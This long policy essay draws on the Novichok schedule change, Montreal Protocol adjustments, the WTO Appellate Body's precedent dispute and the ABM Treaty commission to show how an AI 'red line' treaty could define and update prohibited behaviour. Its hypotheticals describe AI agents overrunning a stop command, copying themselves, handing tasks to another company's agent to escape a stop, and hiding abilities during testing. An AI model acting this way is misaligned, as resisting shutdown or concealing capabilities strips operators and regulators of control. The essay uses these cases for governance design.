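After a detailed agreement takes effect, events can expose what its drafters left out. On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. That June, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists with the agent from a discarded perfume bottle and later died. Britain identified the agent as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

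The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and Novichoks were on none of them. Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but, according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), did not raise them in the negotiations because they wanted to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of poison. Negotiators of an AI red line may face the same difficulty, because an exact description of a dangerous capability could show others what to build.

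The poisoning was still illegal, because under the Convention's "general-purpose criterion" any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose. *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, reproduces the warning that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The schedules only determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection, so the gap weakened monitoring but left the prohibition intact.

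*Article XV Amendments* sets out two procedures for changing the treaty's text. An ordinary amendment needs a majority of all parties to vote for it and none to vote against, and then every state that voted for it must ratify it. Changes to the schedules follow a quicker route without ratification. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this route to propose adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, which carries the strictest controls.

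| Step | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A state submits a proposal | No limit | 16 October 2018 |
| The OPCW's Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 |
| The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019: in favour, by consensus |
| Any state may object | 90 days from the recommendation | 9 April 2019: Russia objected |
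| After an objection, the Conference of all parties decides | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted by consensus |
| The change takes effect for every party | 180 days after official notice | 7 June 2020 |

Without an objection, the change could have taken effect about a year after the proposal. Russia's objection added nearly eight months but could not block the change on its own, because the Conference can decide a matter of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting when it cannot reach consensus.

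Russia had meanwhile made its own five-part proposal. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the Executive Council voted it down in February 2019, largely because OPCW staff had found that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection, so the Conference had to consider both proposals. Russia then dropped the part that did not qualify, and the Conference adopted the two proposals together.

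This was an impressive agreement between governments that were accusing each other of breaking the treaty, but the list was soon out of date again. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, another victim was poisoned, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that April of a similar loophole in one of the new entries, which covered a single compound but not its close relatives.

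Kelle concludes that lists are inherently limited as a way to apply a general prohibition, and recommends that states reaffirm the general-purpose criterion. The same reasoning applies to AI. A list that named self-copying and disobeying a stop command would not cover an agent that arranges for another company's agent to continue its task. A general prohibition alongside the list might cover it, though the first criminal case would raise problems of fair notice.

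### Changing a number and adding an entry

The Montreal Protocol has a still simpler procedure for changing how much of a listed substance countries may produce or consume, and by when. The parties receive a proposed "adjustment" at least six months before they meet. They must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

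The parties have used this power to go much further than the original text. In 1987 they agreed that developed countries would halve their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Through later adjustments they cut it to zero from 1996, except for uses they agreed were essential. In a typical case, the parties adopted adjustments on 7 December 1995 and most took effect on 5 August 1996, as the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records.

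Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol takes a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, on 15 October 2016 in Kigali. The amendment entered into force more than two years later, on 1 January 2019, according to the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The Chemical Weapons Convention is more flexible because its parties can add a whole family of chemicals without ratification.

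An AI treaty would probably need both powers. Parties could shorten a thirty-second stop limit by adjustment as agents became faster, but a newly discovered behaviour would require a new entry. Under either power, governments must agree in advance to be bound by later decisions without ratifying them. The United States, Russia and China have all agreed to this under both treaties. That is encouraging, although none of them saw CFCs or nerve agents as key to its economic future.

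### What the text should settle

If negotiators cannot agree on the full definition, they can still agree on how to complete it. They need to name the body that decides and give it a voting rule. Without a voting rule, they may fall back on consensus, which gave every party a veto in Geneva. The chemical weapons procedure is a better model because it sends objections to the full membership for a decision.

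The body also needs a test for what belongs on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention already had criteria for Schedule 1 when the Novichok dispute began, so states could reject one part of Russia's proposal on technical grounds and accept the rest. Criteria for AI might cover whether a capability would let a system keep operating after its operator tried to stop it, and what evidence a developer must provide that its model lacks that capability.

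Deadlines matter because AI changes quickly. The chemical weapons procedure limits most steps to a few months, but when Russia objected to the Novichok proposal in April 2019, the proposal had to wait until the Conference met in November. It took nearly 20 months to enter into force, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. An AI treaty could require a special session within thirty days of an objection.

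Finally, the agreement should include a rule for the period when a decision is pending. The general prohibition covered Novichoks throughout, but the duty to declare facilities that worked with them began only on 7 June 2020. In April 2018, Russia announced that it would demolish the complex at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks originated. As Costanzi and Koblentz point out, states did not have to declare facilities that they had dismantled before the duty took effect. An AI agreement could use the Beijing signatories' burden of proof as its interim rule, so that a developer may not release a model with a disputed capability until it has shown that the model is safe. Otherwise, a developer that hears of a proposed ban has a reason to release its model before the ban takes effect.

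## Rulings that become precedent: the WTO Appellate Body

States can also leave a definition to judges. From 1995 to 2019 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a seven-member court of appeal, gave precise meanings to deliberately vague terms across much of international trade law. Later panels usually followed its rulings, which became de facto precedents even though no text made them binding beyond the case at hand. The United States eventually stopped the Appellate Body's work by refusing to agree to new judges.

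### From complaint to ruling

A dispute begins when one WTO member complains that another's trade measure breaks a WTO agreement. If the two governments cannot settle it in talks, the complainant asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits, to set up a panel. The respondent can refuse the first request but not the second. On 24 November 2026, the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The panel, normally three people, establishes the facts and interprets the agreement. If it finds a breach, it recommends that the respondent bring the measure into line.

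Either side can appeal on points of law. Three Appellate Body members hear the appeal and can uphold, modify or reverse the panel's legal findings. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the result unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This "negative consensus" makes adoption practically automatic. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, the losing government could block adoption. After adoption, the respondent gets a deadline for changing its measure. If it misses the deadline, the complainant can seek permission to retaliate.

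The negotiators expected few appeals, and only on narrow questions. But governments appealed about 70% of panel decisions, according to *The Rule of Precedent and the Role of the Appellate Body* (Bacchus and Lester, 2020). The article defends the Appellate Body, which James Bacchus once chaired.

### Texts meant to prevent precedent

Because a losing state could no longer block a ruling, the negotiators tried to limit what rulings could do. Under Article 3.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the agreement that governs the procedure, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" that members have accepted. Article 19.2 repeats the limit for panels and the Appellate Body. Article IX:2 of the WTO Agreement gives members the "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations, which requires a three-fourths majority.

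But Article 3.2 also gives the system the job of clarifying the agreements and providing "security and predictability". Governments and traders can predict very little if each panel interprets the same words afresh. Bacchus and Lester recall that GATT panels disagreed about one of the most basic rules in trade law, the duty to treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones. When a judge chooses between two plausible readings, the winner and loser will disagree about whether the judge clarified the text or added to it. The negotiators did not say how to tell the difference, and in practice they left the Appellate Body to police itself.

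The Appellate Body moved toward precedent gradually. In 1996, in a case about Japanese taxes on alcohol, it held that earlier panel reports create "legitimate expectations" and that panels should take relevant ones into account, but that a report binds only the parties to the dispute. In 2001 it told a panel that it would have expected the panel to use the Appellate Body's earlier reasoning. By the end of 2004 it was saying that panels should be expected to rely on its conclusions, especially where the issues were the same.

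### Zeroing and "cogent reasons"

The sharpest conflict was over an accounting method called "zeroing". A company "dumps" a product when it sells it abroad for less than at home, and the importing country may charge an extra duty to make up the difference. Suppose a steelmaker charges $100 a tonne at home and exports two tonnes, one at $90 and one at $110. Its average export price equals its home price, so on average it has not dumped. An authority that uses zeroing counts the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treats the $10 surplus on the second as zero. It therefore finds $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, a margin of 5%.

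The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. It requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and it requires panels to accept a national authority's reading when the text permits more than one. The United States had sought the second provision and relied on it to defend zeroing.

The Appellate Body first ruled against zeroing in 2001, when India challenged European duties on bed linen. In 2004 it ruled against the American version in a case about Canadian lumber. The European Union and Japan then won rulings in 2006 and 2007 that covered later stages of the process, including the periodic reviews in which American officials set the final duty. The panel that heard Mexico's complaint about duties on stainless steel nonetheless accepted zeroing in periodic reviews.

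In April 2008 the Appellate Body reversed that panel. It observed that members cite past reports in their arguments and take them into account when they change their own laws. It concluded from this and from the aim of "security and predictability" that adjudicators will answer the same legal question in the same way in later cases "absent cogent reasons", a phrase that does not appear in the WTO agreements.

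The United States missed its 30 April 2009 compliance deadline and reached only a partial settlement with Mexico in April 2013, according to *Legalization and Compliance* (Kucik, Peritz and Puig, 2022). The American Iron and Steel Institute, an industry group, had urged the Commerce Department not to change its method, arguing that WTO members' obligations should change only through negotiation.

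### The American objection and a reply

Ten years after the ruling, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) set out its legal case in *U.S. Statements at the December 18, 2018, DSB Meeting* (2018). USTR argued that because Article IX:2 allows only members to adopt interpretations, a report cannot have the same effect merely because the Dispute Settlement Body adopted it. All members can take part in adopting an interpretation, normally by consensus, whereas only a handful may take part in a dispute, and negative consensus means that the report needs hardly any support to be adopted.

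USTR also argued that each panel has a duty to assess the matter objectively for itself. A panel may use earlier reasoning that it finds persuasive, but in USTR's view it fails in this duty if it simply applies that reasoning. USTR added that precedent would lock in mistakes, and that favouring it means believing the Appellate Body finds the best interpretation the first time it considers a question.

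Bacchus and Lester reply that the Appellate Body never claimed to create binding precedent. Panels remained free to disagree if they explained why, and "cogent" means little more than persuasive. They point out that the European side proposed the phrase "cogent reasons" in the stainless steel case and that the United States used it too. American lawyers, like everyone else, cite past rulings that help their case and distinguish those that don't. In April 2019, a panel in another dispute over Canadian lumber applied the "cogent reasons" test and departed from the Appellate Body's reasoning. Bacchus and Lester think the disagreement is mainly about words and that the United States really wanted more freedom to impose duties.

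They are probably right about the aim, but the wording matters more than they acknowledge. They cite the Canadian trade official Rob McDougall, who noticed that the two tests set opposite defaults. Under "cogent reasons" a panel follows an earlier ruling unless it has a reason not to, while under the American test it follows the ruling only if it has a reason to. The default decides the case when both readings are plausible, which is common when a text is deliberately vague. The Appellate Body also judged whether a panel's reasons for rejecting the Appellate Body's own reading were good enough, and it ruled against the stainless steel panel even though that panel had explained its disagreement. The 2019 panel is weaker evidence of panels' freedom than it seems, because Canada appealed and the Appellate Body stopped working before it could decide.

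Under the American alternative, one panel could permit zeroing in January and another could forbid it in June, leaving governments with no settled law to follow. USTR did not explain how its test would avoid this, and Bacchus and Lester fairly complain that USTR never offered a working replacement.

### How one member stopped the appeals

WTO members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus, so any single member can block an appointment. The United States blocked every appointment until only three judges remained, the minimum needed to hear an appeal.

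WTO members tried to meet the United States' objections. David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, led talks that produced a draft decision on 28 November 2019. Its "Walker Principles" stated that "precedent is not created through WTO dispute settlement proceedings" and asked panels to consider earlier reports only as far as they found them relevant. The draft gave the United States most of what it had asked for on precedent, but the United States rejected it. It also objected to late reports, rulings on unnecessary questions and judges who finished cases after their terms had ended. By 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals.

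Panels still hear cases, but the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and leave the case unresolved. This is known as appealing "into the void". The United States did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled on its clean energy tax credits in a case brought by China, as SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* recounts. The European Union, one of the system's main defenders, had done the same in November 2025 in a dispute with Indonesia. According to the EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026), the EU had repeatedly invited Indonesia to agree to another form of appeal. The EU also told members that it did not find the panel's reasoning persuasive and would not expect other panels to rely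 on it, which is close to the American position on precedent.

Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that on 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the Appellate Body for the hundredth time. By 24 November it had done so 102 times. Colombia spoke for the 132 WTO members behind the proposal to start the process. The United States said it had identified 56 examples of overreach by the Appellate Body between 2000 and 2019, and rejected the argument that the body should operate while members discuss reform.

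Those discussions have moved slowly, and members missed their own 2024 deadline for restoring a working system. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which covers the talks up to September, found no reported movement on dispute settlement since December 2024. In October members discussed options including making panel reports final, but that month Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) still rated the prospects of agreement on wider reform as poor.

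### Appeals without the United States

Other members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It took effect on 30 April 2020, according to the European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020). When two participants have a dispute, they agree that three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, will hear any appeal. The arbitrators have 90 days from the notice of appeal to issue an award, which binds the parties without a vote by the Dispute Settlement Body.

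The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4% of world trade. The 62 include the EU and each of its 27 member states, as well as China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) does not list the United States, India or Indonesia among the participants.

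WTO members have rarely used the interim appeal arrangement. By March 2026 arbitrators had issued two awards, according to WTO Plurilaterals, a website that tracks agreements among groups of WTO members. One concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and the other China's treatment of European intellectual property. Turkey and the EU also arranged a similar appeal in a single case about medicines. More may follow, since the EU and China have agreed to arbitrate any appeal over European duties on Chinese electric vehicles, under the WTO's *Agreed Procedures for Arbitration under Article 25 of the DSU*.

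Governments may settle or accept a panel's ruling when they know an appeal would bind them, so a small number of appeals does not prove that the arrangement has failed. Costa Rica accepted a ruling on Mexican avocados without appealing. WTO Plurilaterals also cites the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc's finding that participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. That is encouraging, but governments that volunteer for binding appeals may already have been less inclined to impose barriers.

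Replacing the court has not ended the argument about overreach. In the frozen fries case, the arbitrators interpreted the clause on permissible readings, which the United States had relied on in the zeroing disputes. The trade lawyer Alan Yanovich questioned whether they needed to, since Colombia had not challenged the panel's findings on that point, and suggested that some might see the award as activism.

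### Does precedent reduce compliance?

Kucik and colleagues tested whether states resist rulings that stretch earlier ones. They studied 415 disputes from 1995 to 2015 and identified 5,576 occasions on which the Appellate Body used an earlier decision. They sorted these uses into four types:

| Type of use | What the Appellate Body did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Applied an earlier reading directly | 4,246 | 77% |
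| Extend | Applied it to an area of law or situation that the earlier case had not covered | 575 | 10% |
| Narrow | Limited the earlier reading | 374 | 7% |
| Distinguish | Explained why it did not fit | 323 | 6% |

The four types add up to only 5,518, but the discrepancy is small and hardly affects the shares. Extensions appeared in 61 of the 90 reports that used precedent.

Respondents lost 158 of the rulings in the sample and complied on time in slightly under half of those cases. Kucik and colleagues put the number at 75 in the text of their article but at 72 in a table.

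The main statistical model predicts a 0.51 chance of on-time compliance when a ruling contains no extensions of precedent and 0.23 when it contains about seven. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.43. A different type of model gives a smaller fall, from 0.49 to 0.29. Among governments that eventually complied, those facing rulings with more extensions tended to take longer. Neither the number of precedents followed nor the number narrowed had a statistically significant link with on-time compliance.

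These predictions come from a regression that compares rulings while holding other measured factors constant. Those factors included the number of other countries that joined the case, the relative size of the two economies and how much the respondent exported to the complainant. They also included whether the United States was the respondent, whether the case concerned dumping, how often the Appellate Body had ruled on the issue before and whether compliance required new legislation. The result held in further tests, including one that adjusted for which cases reached the Appellate Body.

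This does not prove that extensions caused the delays, because the Appellate Body did not extend rulings at random. Judges have more reason to extend an old ruling when a dispute concerns an unfamiliar measure, and that measure may be harder to repeal because it is unfamiliar. Long, complicated cases also leave room for more extensions. Kucik and colleagues estimated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to overturn their result and judged the finding robust, but their test cannot rule out such a factor.

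The coding also requires judgment. Their main illustration is the stainless steel case, which they treat as an extension because they say the Appellate Body had found no clear ban on zeroing in the 2004 lumber case. But it had upheld a finding against the United States in that case, though for a different stage of the process. One doubtful example does not invalidate a large dataset, but it shows how easily two careful readers could disagree about what counts as an extension.

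A state's compliance record is also a poor guide to whether it supports a court. The EU wants the Appellate Body back and the United States does not, even though the United States complied on time with 26 of 58 adverse rulings (45%) and the EU with 7 of 28 (25%).

Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2025), in *Rewriting Precedent*, report that the Appellate Body modified its interpretations to promote compliance. Such changes come gradually and may arrive too late to prevent a backlash. An earlier chapter, *The Appellate Body's Judicial Pathway*, found that the Appellate Body modified precedent regularly, especially where states had failed to comply in the past. This weakens USTR's claim that precedent locks in mistakes. But the same practice would be alarming for a red line, because a state could loosen the prohibition by ignoring it.

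### Lessons for an AI tribunal

Suppose a treaty bars states from letting companies operate AI systems without meaningful human control, and a tribunal hears complaints between states. In its first case, about the ten-minute overrun, the tribunal rules that control is lost whenever an agent fails to stop immediately. That ruling matters to every state with an AI industry, though only two of those states argued the case.

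The treaty could let its parties overturn that reading for future cases. WTO members have this power under Article IX:2, but Bacchus and Lester report that they had never used it and take this as a sign that few members disliked the rulings. The WTO's habit of deciding by consensus seems at least as good an explanation, because a government that has just won a case has every reason to object. An AI treaty could instead require a vote on each new reading within six months. Even a vote would have done little to satisfy the United States over zeroing, since the EU, Japan, Canada and Mexico had all brought complaints against it and the required three-fourths of members would hardly have taken its side. An override helps only when most states think the judges are mistaken, so it would not reassure a powerful state in the minority. Parties might also use it to loosen a red line just after a valuable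 model had crossed it, so loosening should need a larger majority than tightening.

The WTO record gives much stronger support for appointments that no single state can block. If members could have filled vacancies by majority vote after a deadline, or if judges had stayed until their successors arrived, the Appellate Body would still have had enough members to hear appeals. The second rule would also have answered the American complaint about judges who served past their terms. Neither rule would have made the United States accept the rulings, and the country might have left the WTO or never joined on those terms. American participation matters more for AI than for trade, because the MPIA can cover most of world trade without the United States, but an AI tribunal that the United States had not joined would have no authority over the country that is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

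A treaty can also reduce the damage from a blocked appeals court by keeping the first ruling in force unless an appeal succeeds. Under the WTO's rule, an appealed ruling has no effect until the appeal is decided, so a developer's home state could appeal to a court that cannot hear the case while the AI agent kept running.

Stating how much weight past rulings carry is easy and useful, but it probably would not have saved the Appellate Body. The Walker Principles denied that rulings create precedent, and the United States still rejected them. Puig and Kucik, in *Extending Trade Law Precedent*, also doubt that a better definition of precedent's value would cure the mistrust. An AI treaty has a different reason to include a definition, which is that developers need to know whether the first ruling applies to them. The treaty could require later judges to follow a ruling unless they give written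 reasons, and let someone other than the judges who made the earlier ruling decide whether those reasons are good enough. States would find this easier to accept at the start, before they know which side of the first case they will be on.

Limits on extending past rulings are the hardest to design. The tribunal could safely apply its stop-command ruling to another agent that ignored a stop command, but using the same idea of control to decide when an agent may copy itself would extend the ruling. The compliance data show only a correlation, but they give some reason for caution about such extensions. WTO negotiators had already forbidden judges to add to members' obligations, but this did not prevent the conflict because the judges decided what counted as adding.

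An AI treaty could provide that an interpretation that extends its text has no force beyond the case until member governments confirm it. This would leave operators uncertain about new behaviour. If an agent handed its task to another company's agent before stopping, for example, the tribunal could rule against its operator, but other operators would not know whether the ruling applied to them until governments had voted.

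## Treaty commissions that settle definitions after entry into force

Governments can also interpret a treaty themselves through an implementation commission, a body of states' representatives that the treaty sets up to settle questions about its operation. Its members are usually diplomats, military officers and engineers who take instructions from their governments. They usually meet in private and decide by consensus, so no state has to accept a definition it has rejected. They can also record an agreed interpretation without amending the treaty, which often avoids a second round of ratification.

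A commission for an AI red line could treat the ten-minute overrun as a technical question, without putting any company or state on trial. It could also fail to agree and leave "meaningful human control" as vague as before, and Cold War arms control produced both results.

### How an agreed reading gets legal force

Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, their context and the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3)(a) adds any "subsequent agreement between the parties" about what the treaty means or how it applies. Article 31(3)(b) adds the parties' later practice, if it establishes that they agree on the meaning.

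If the parties to an AI treaty sign a statement that an agent is out of control when it runs for more than thirty seconds after a stop command, that statement is a subsequent agreement. If they sign nothing, but for years every party treats overruns of less than a minute as ordinary faults and none objects, that may be subsequent practice. Practice is harder to prove, because a government that stayed silent may not have noticed what the others were doing.

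An interpreter must take a subsequent agreement on a treaty's meaning "into account", which gives it great weight but does not let it replace the text. The agreement must include all the parties. In a case that Australia had brought against Japan, the International Court of Justice held in 2014 that International Whaling Commission resolutions adopted without Japan's support could not count as a subsequent agreement on the meaning of the whaling convention.

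The line between interpreting a treaty and amending it is no clearer for these commissions than it was at the WTO. If every party accepts a commission's reading, no government is left to object that the commission amended the treaty, but a national legislature may still object that it approved a different one.

### "Tested in an ABM mode"

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972 to limit defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles they aimed at each other. The treaty did not limit defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, so a country might have built a missile shield and called it air defence. To prevent this, Article VI barred both countries from giving other systems the ability to counter strategic missiles and from testing those systems "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define.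 The United States issued its own definition at the signing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to it.

In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking strategic missiles in flight. The United States raised the matter in early 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had created for such questions. The activity soon stopped. The commission met in Geneva, with one commissioner from each country, and kept its proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them.

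The two sides did not agree on a definition until 1 November 1978. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* (1978) defined "tested in an ABM mode" by listing the events that counted. An interceptor missile met the definition if it had tried to intercept a strategic missile, successfully or not, or had been launched from an ABM launcher, in either case under the guidance of an ABM radar. A radar met it if, for example, it had tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor toward it. Practice targets that flew like strategic missiles counted as strategic missiles.

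The statement excluded early-warning radars, radars that track objects in space and radars that serve only as measuring instruments in weapons tests. Other radars did not count merely because a strategic missile crossed their field of view during normal operation. The parties also promised not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same range at the same time, because an observer might be unable to tell what was happening.

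The two sides left some questions for the commission. If either side developed interceptors that did not need an ABM radar, the commission would have to discuss and agree on how the definition applied to them. It would also take up doubts about individual radars, as the American commissioner confirmed in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*.

A similar commission could make good progress on the ten-minute overrun. It could decide that an agent has disobeyed a stop command if it starts any new external action after receiving the command, whether or not it halts later. It could exclude a file transfer already under way and a command still waiting in a queue. It could forbid operators from testing stop commands on agents doing live work, to keep the evidence clear. It could hold further discussions before deciding about agents that hand their tasks to other agents. These decisions would answer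 several of the adjudicator's questions, but not who is responsible or whether a violation requires harm.

Proof would be harder to obtain for AI than for missiles. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and notes the common objection that AI is digital and difficult to detect. Each superpower could watch the other's missile tests from a distance, but the logs of a stop command are on the operator's computers, so an AI commission would need a right to see them.

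Secrecy was another weakness. In 1979 Buchheim gave senators both an unclassified and a classified statement about the commission, and the published transcript of the U.S. Senate (1979) hearing has deletions. As late as April 2000, the Congressional Research Service reported that the provisions of the 1978 definition were still classified. The secrecy was tolerable when two governments controlled all the relevant weapons. But private companies build most advanced AI, and they can't follow a definition they aren't allowed to read. A European court would also have trouble reconciling punishment under a secret definition with the requirement of fair notice.

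### The broad and narrow readings of 1985

The commission could still agree on technical details in 1985. On 6 June its members extended the 1978 restrictions on shared test ranges by agreeing that neither side would launch ABM interceptors at such a range while air-defence components there were operating. The Standing Consultative Commission (1985) described this common understanding as a further development of the earlier text. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that the same two-month session produced a second understanding, on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

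Four months later, the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed far more testing. President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included weapons in space. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

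On the narrow reading, the word "currently" showed that the three components were only examples from 1972, so a laser in space that did the same job was also an ABM system, and Article V banned testing it. On the broad reading, the three components were the definition, so Article V did not cover lasers at all. Supporters of the broad reading relied on a statement attached to the treaty, in which the parties agreed to discuss limits on future systems based on "other physical principles". They asked why the parties would need to discuss limits on systems that the treaty already banned. Supporters of the narrow reading replied that the statement concerned fixed, land-based systems, which the treaty allowed in small numbers.

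The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the broad reading, if anything, more reasonable legally. It also objected that the narrow reading would prevent realistic tests of space-based rockets and keep airborne sensors from reaching full performance. These limits explain why the programme's supporters wanted the broad reading, but they are not evidence of what the two countries agreed in 1972.

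The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but said the programme would stay within the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn concluded in 1987 that the negotiating record did not support the broad reading, and Congress restricted spending on tests that would have relied on it. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The United States settled the question through its domestic politics because the commission could not have ruled against either of its two members.

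Drafters of an AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake. If they define an AI agent as a system "currently consisting of" a language model and software tools, a developer with a different kind of model can argue that the red line does not apply. The drafters should say whether the list of components is complete.

### Speed limits that never took effect

The treaty also left "strategic" missiles undefined, which caused trouble in the 1990s. Iraq's missile attacks during the 1991 Gulf War had increased American interest in theatre missile defence, which protects troops and cities from shorter-range missiles. The treaty limited such defences only if they could counter strategic missiles. In 1972 the parties had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s that missile had gone out of service, and China had a theatre missile with a range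 of 3,500 kilometres. If the old figure still applied, a defence against the Chinese missile could count as an ABM system.

Talks began in late 1993. The United States proposed to count only interceptors that had demonstrated they could destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometres per second. Modern strategic missiles reportedly reached at least 7. Russia objected that a system might have that ability without demonstrating it in a test. It wanted a limit of 3 kilometres per second for both targets and interceptors. The US Army's main new interceptor, at about 2.8, would have met the interceptor limit, but two Navy designs, at 4 to 4.8, would not.

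Likewise, some proposals for an AI red line on self-replication prohibit the act, while others prohibit the ability. Russia's worry applies more strongly here because a model may hide an ability during testing.

The commission deadlocked over faster interceptors until Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework in Helsinki in March 1997. The commission then completed the detailed texts and referred them to governments for approval, according to the Acronym Institute. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed them on 26 September 1997.

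| | Slower interceptors | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of interceptor | Up to 3 km per second | Above 3 km per second |
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest-range target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Space-based interceptors | Not covered | Banned |
| Does the system comply with the treaty? | Yes, if tests stay within the limits | Each country decides for itself, using the 1978 definition |

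The rule for slower interceptors was clear and useful, but the rule for faster ones left the main disagreement unresolved. The parties promised to consult about new technology. The Clinton administration said this promise gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers thought it required both countries to agree before the United States could deploy a faster system.

The 1997 texts also raised the question of who had to approve an interpretation. The Clinton administration first said the talks were meant to clarify the treaty, which did not need the Senate's consent. It later conceded that even the agreement on slower interceptors would change the treaty in substance, and in March 1997 it promised to submit the texts to the Senate. Some members of Congress opposed any agreement that would prolong the treaty. The administration waited to submit the texts until Russia's parliament approved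 START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty. The parliament did so in April 2000, but made START II's entry into force depend on American approval of the 1997 texts. The administration never submitted them, so they never took effect.

The 1978 and 1985 agreements had taken effect without a Senate vote. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. It ended on 13 June 2002, leaving the commission's definitions with no treaty to apply to.

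A consensus commission seems to work best when neither side loses much by accepting a definition. Under an AI treaty, it might quickly settle how to treat queued commands and half-finished transfers. It would take much longer to agree on a capability limit that could stop one country's leading developer from releasing its next model.

### A definition adopted by vote

Treaty bodies can avoid deadlock by voting. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails, and they did so in 2021 on the use of chemicals for law enforcement. The Convention lets states use toxic chemicals for this purpose, including riot control, but does not list the chemicals that police may use. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of powerful anaesthetics, and more than 120 hostages died. Other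 governments feared that states could use the law enforcement exception to develop similar chemicals for war.

On 1 December 2021, the Conference of all parties adopted an understanding that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Eighty-five states voted in favour, 10 voted against and 33 abstained. Abstentions do not count, so the proposal won 89% of the votes cast, but its supporters made up only 44% of the 193 parties.

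Opponents, including Russia, China and Iran, broadly argued that the parties needed more technical discussion and should not use a majority vote to change what the Convention permits. The first argument was rather weak, since nearly twenty years had passed since the siege and the Convention's scientific advisers had warned that such aerosols could not be used safely because nobody can control how much each person breathes in.

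The second was stronger. Under the reasoning in the whaling case, an understanding that ten parties rejected is not an agreement of "the parties" under Article 31(3)(a). The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, similarly concluded in 2018 that a decision by a conference of parties counts only so far as it expresses agreement in substance between the parties, whatever the voting procedure. The 2021 understanding may still help an interpreter, and a state that voted for it would struggle to defend using such an aerosol. But it is weakest against the states that voted against it, including the one whose conduct prompted the debate.

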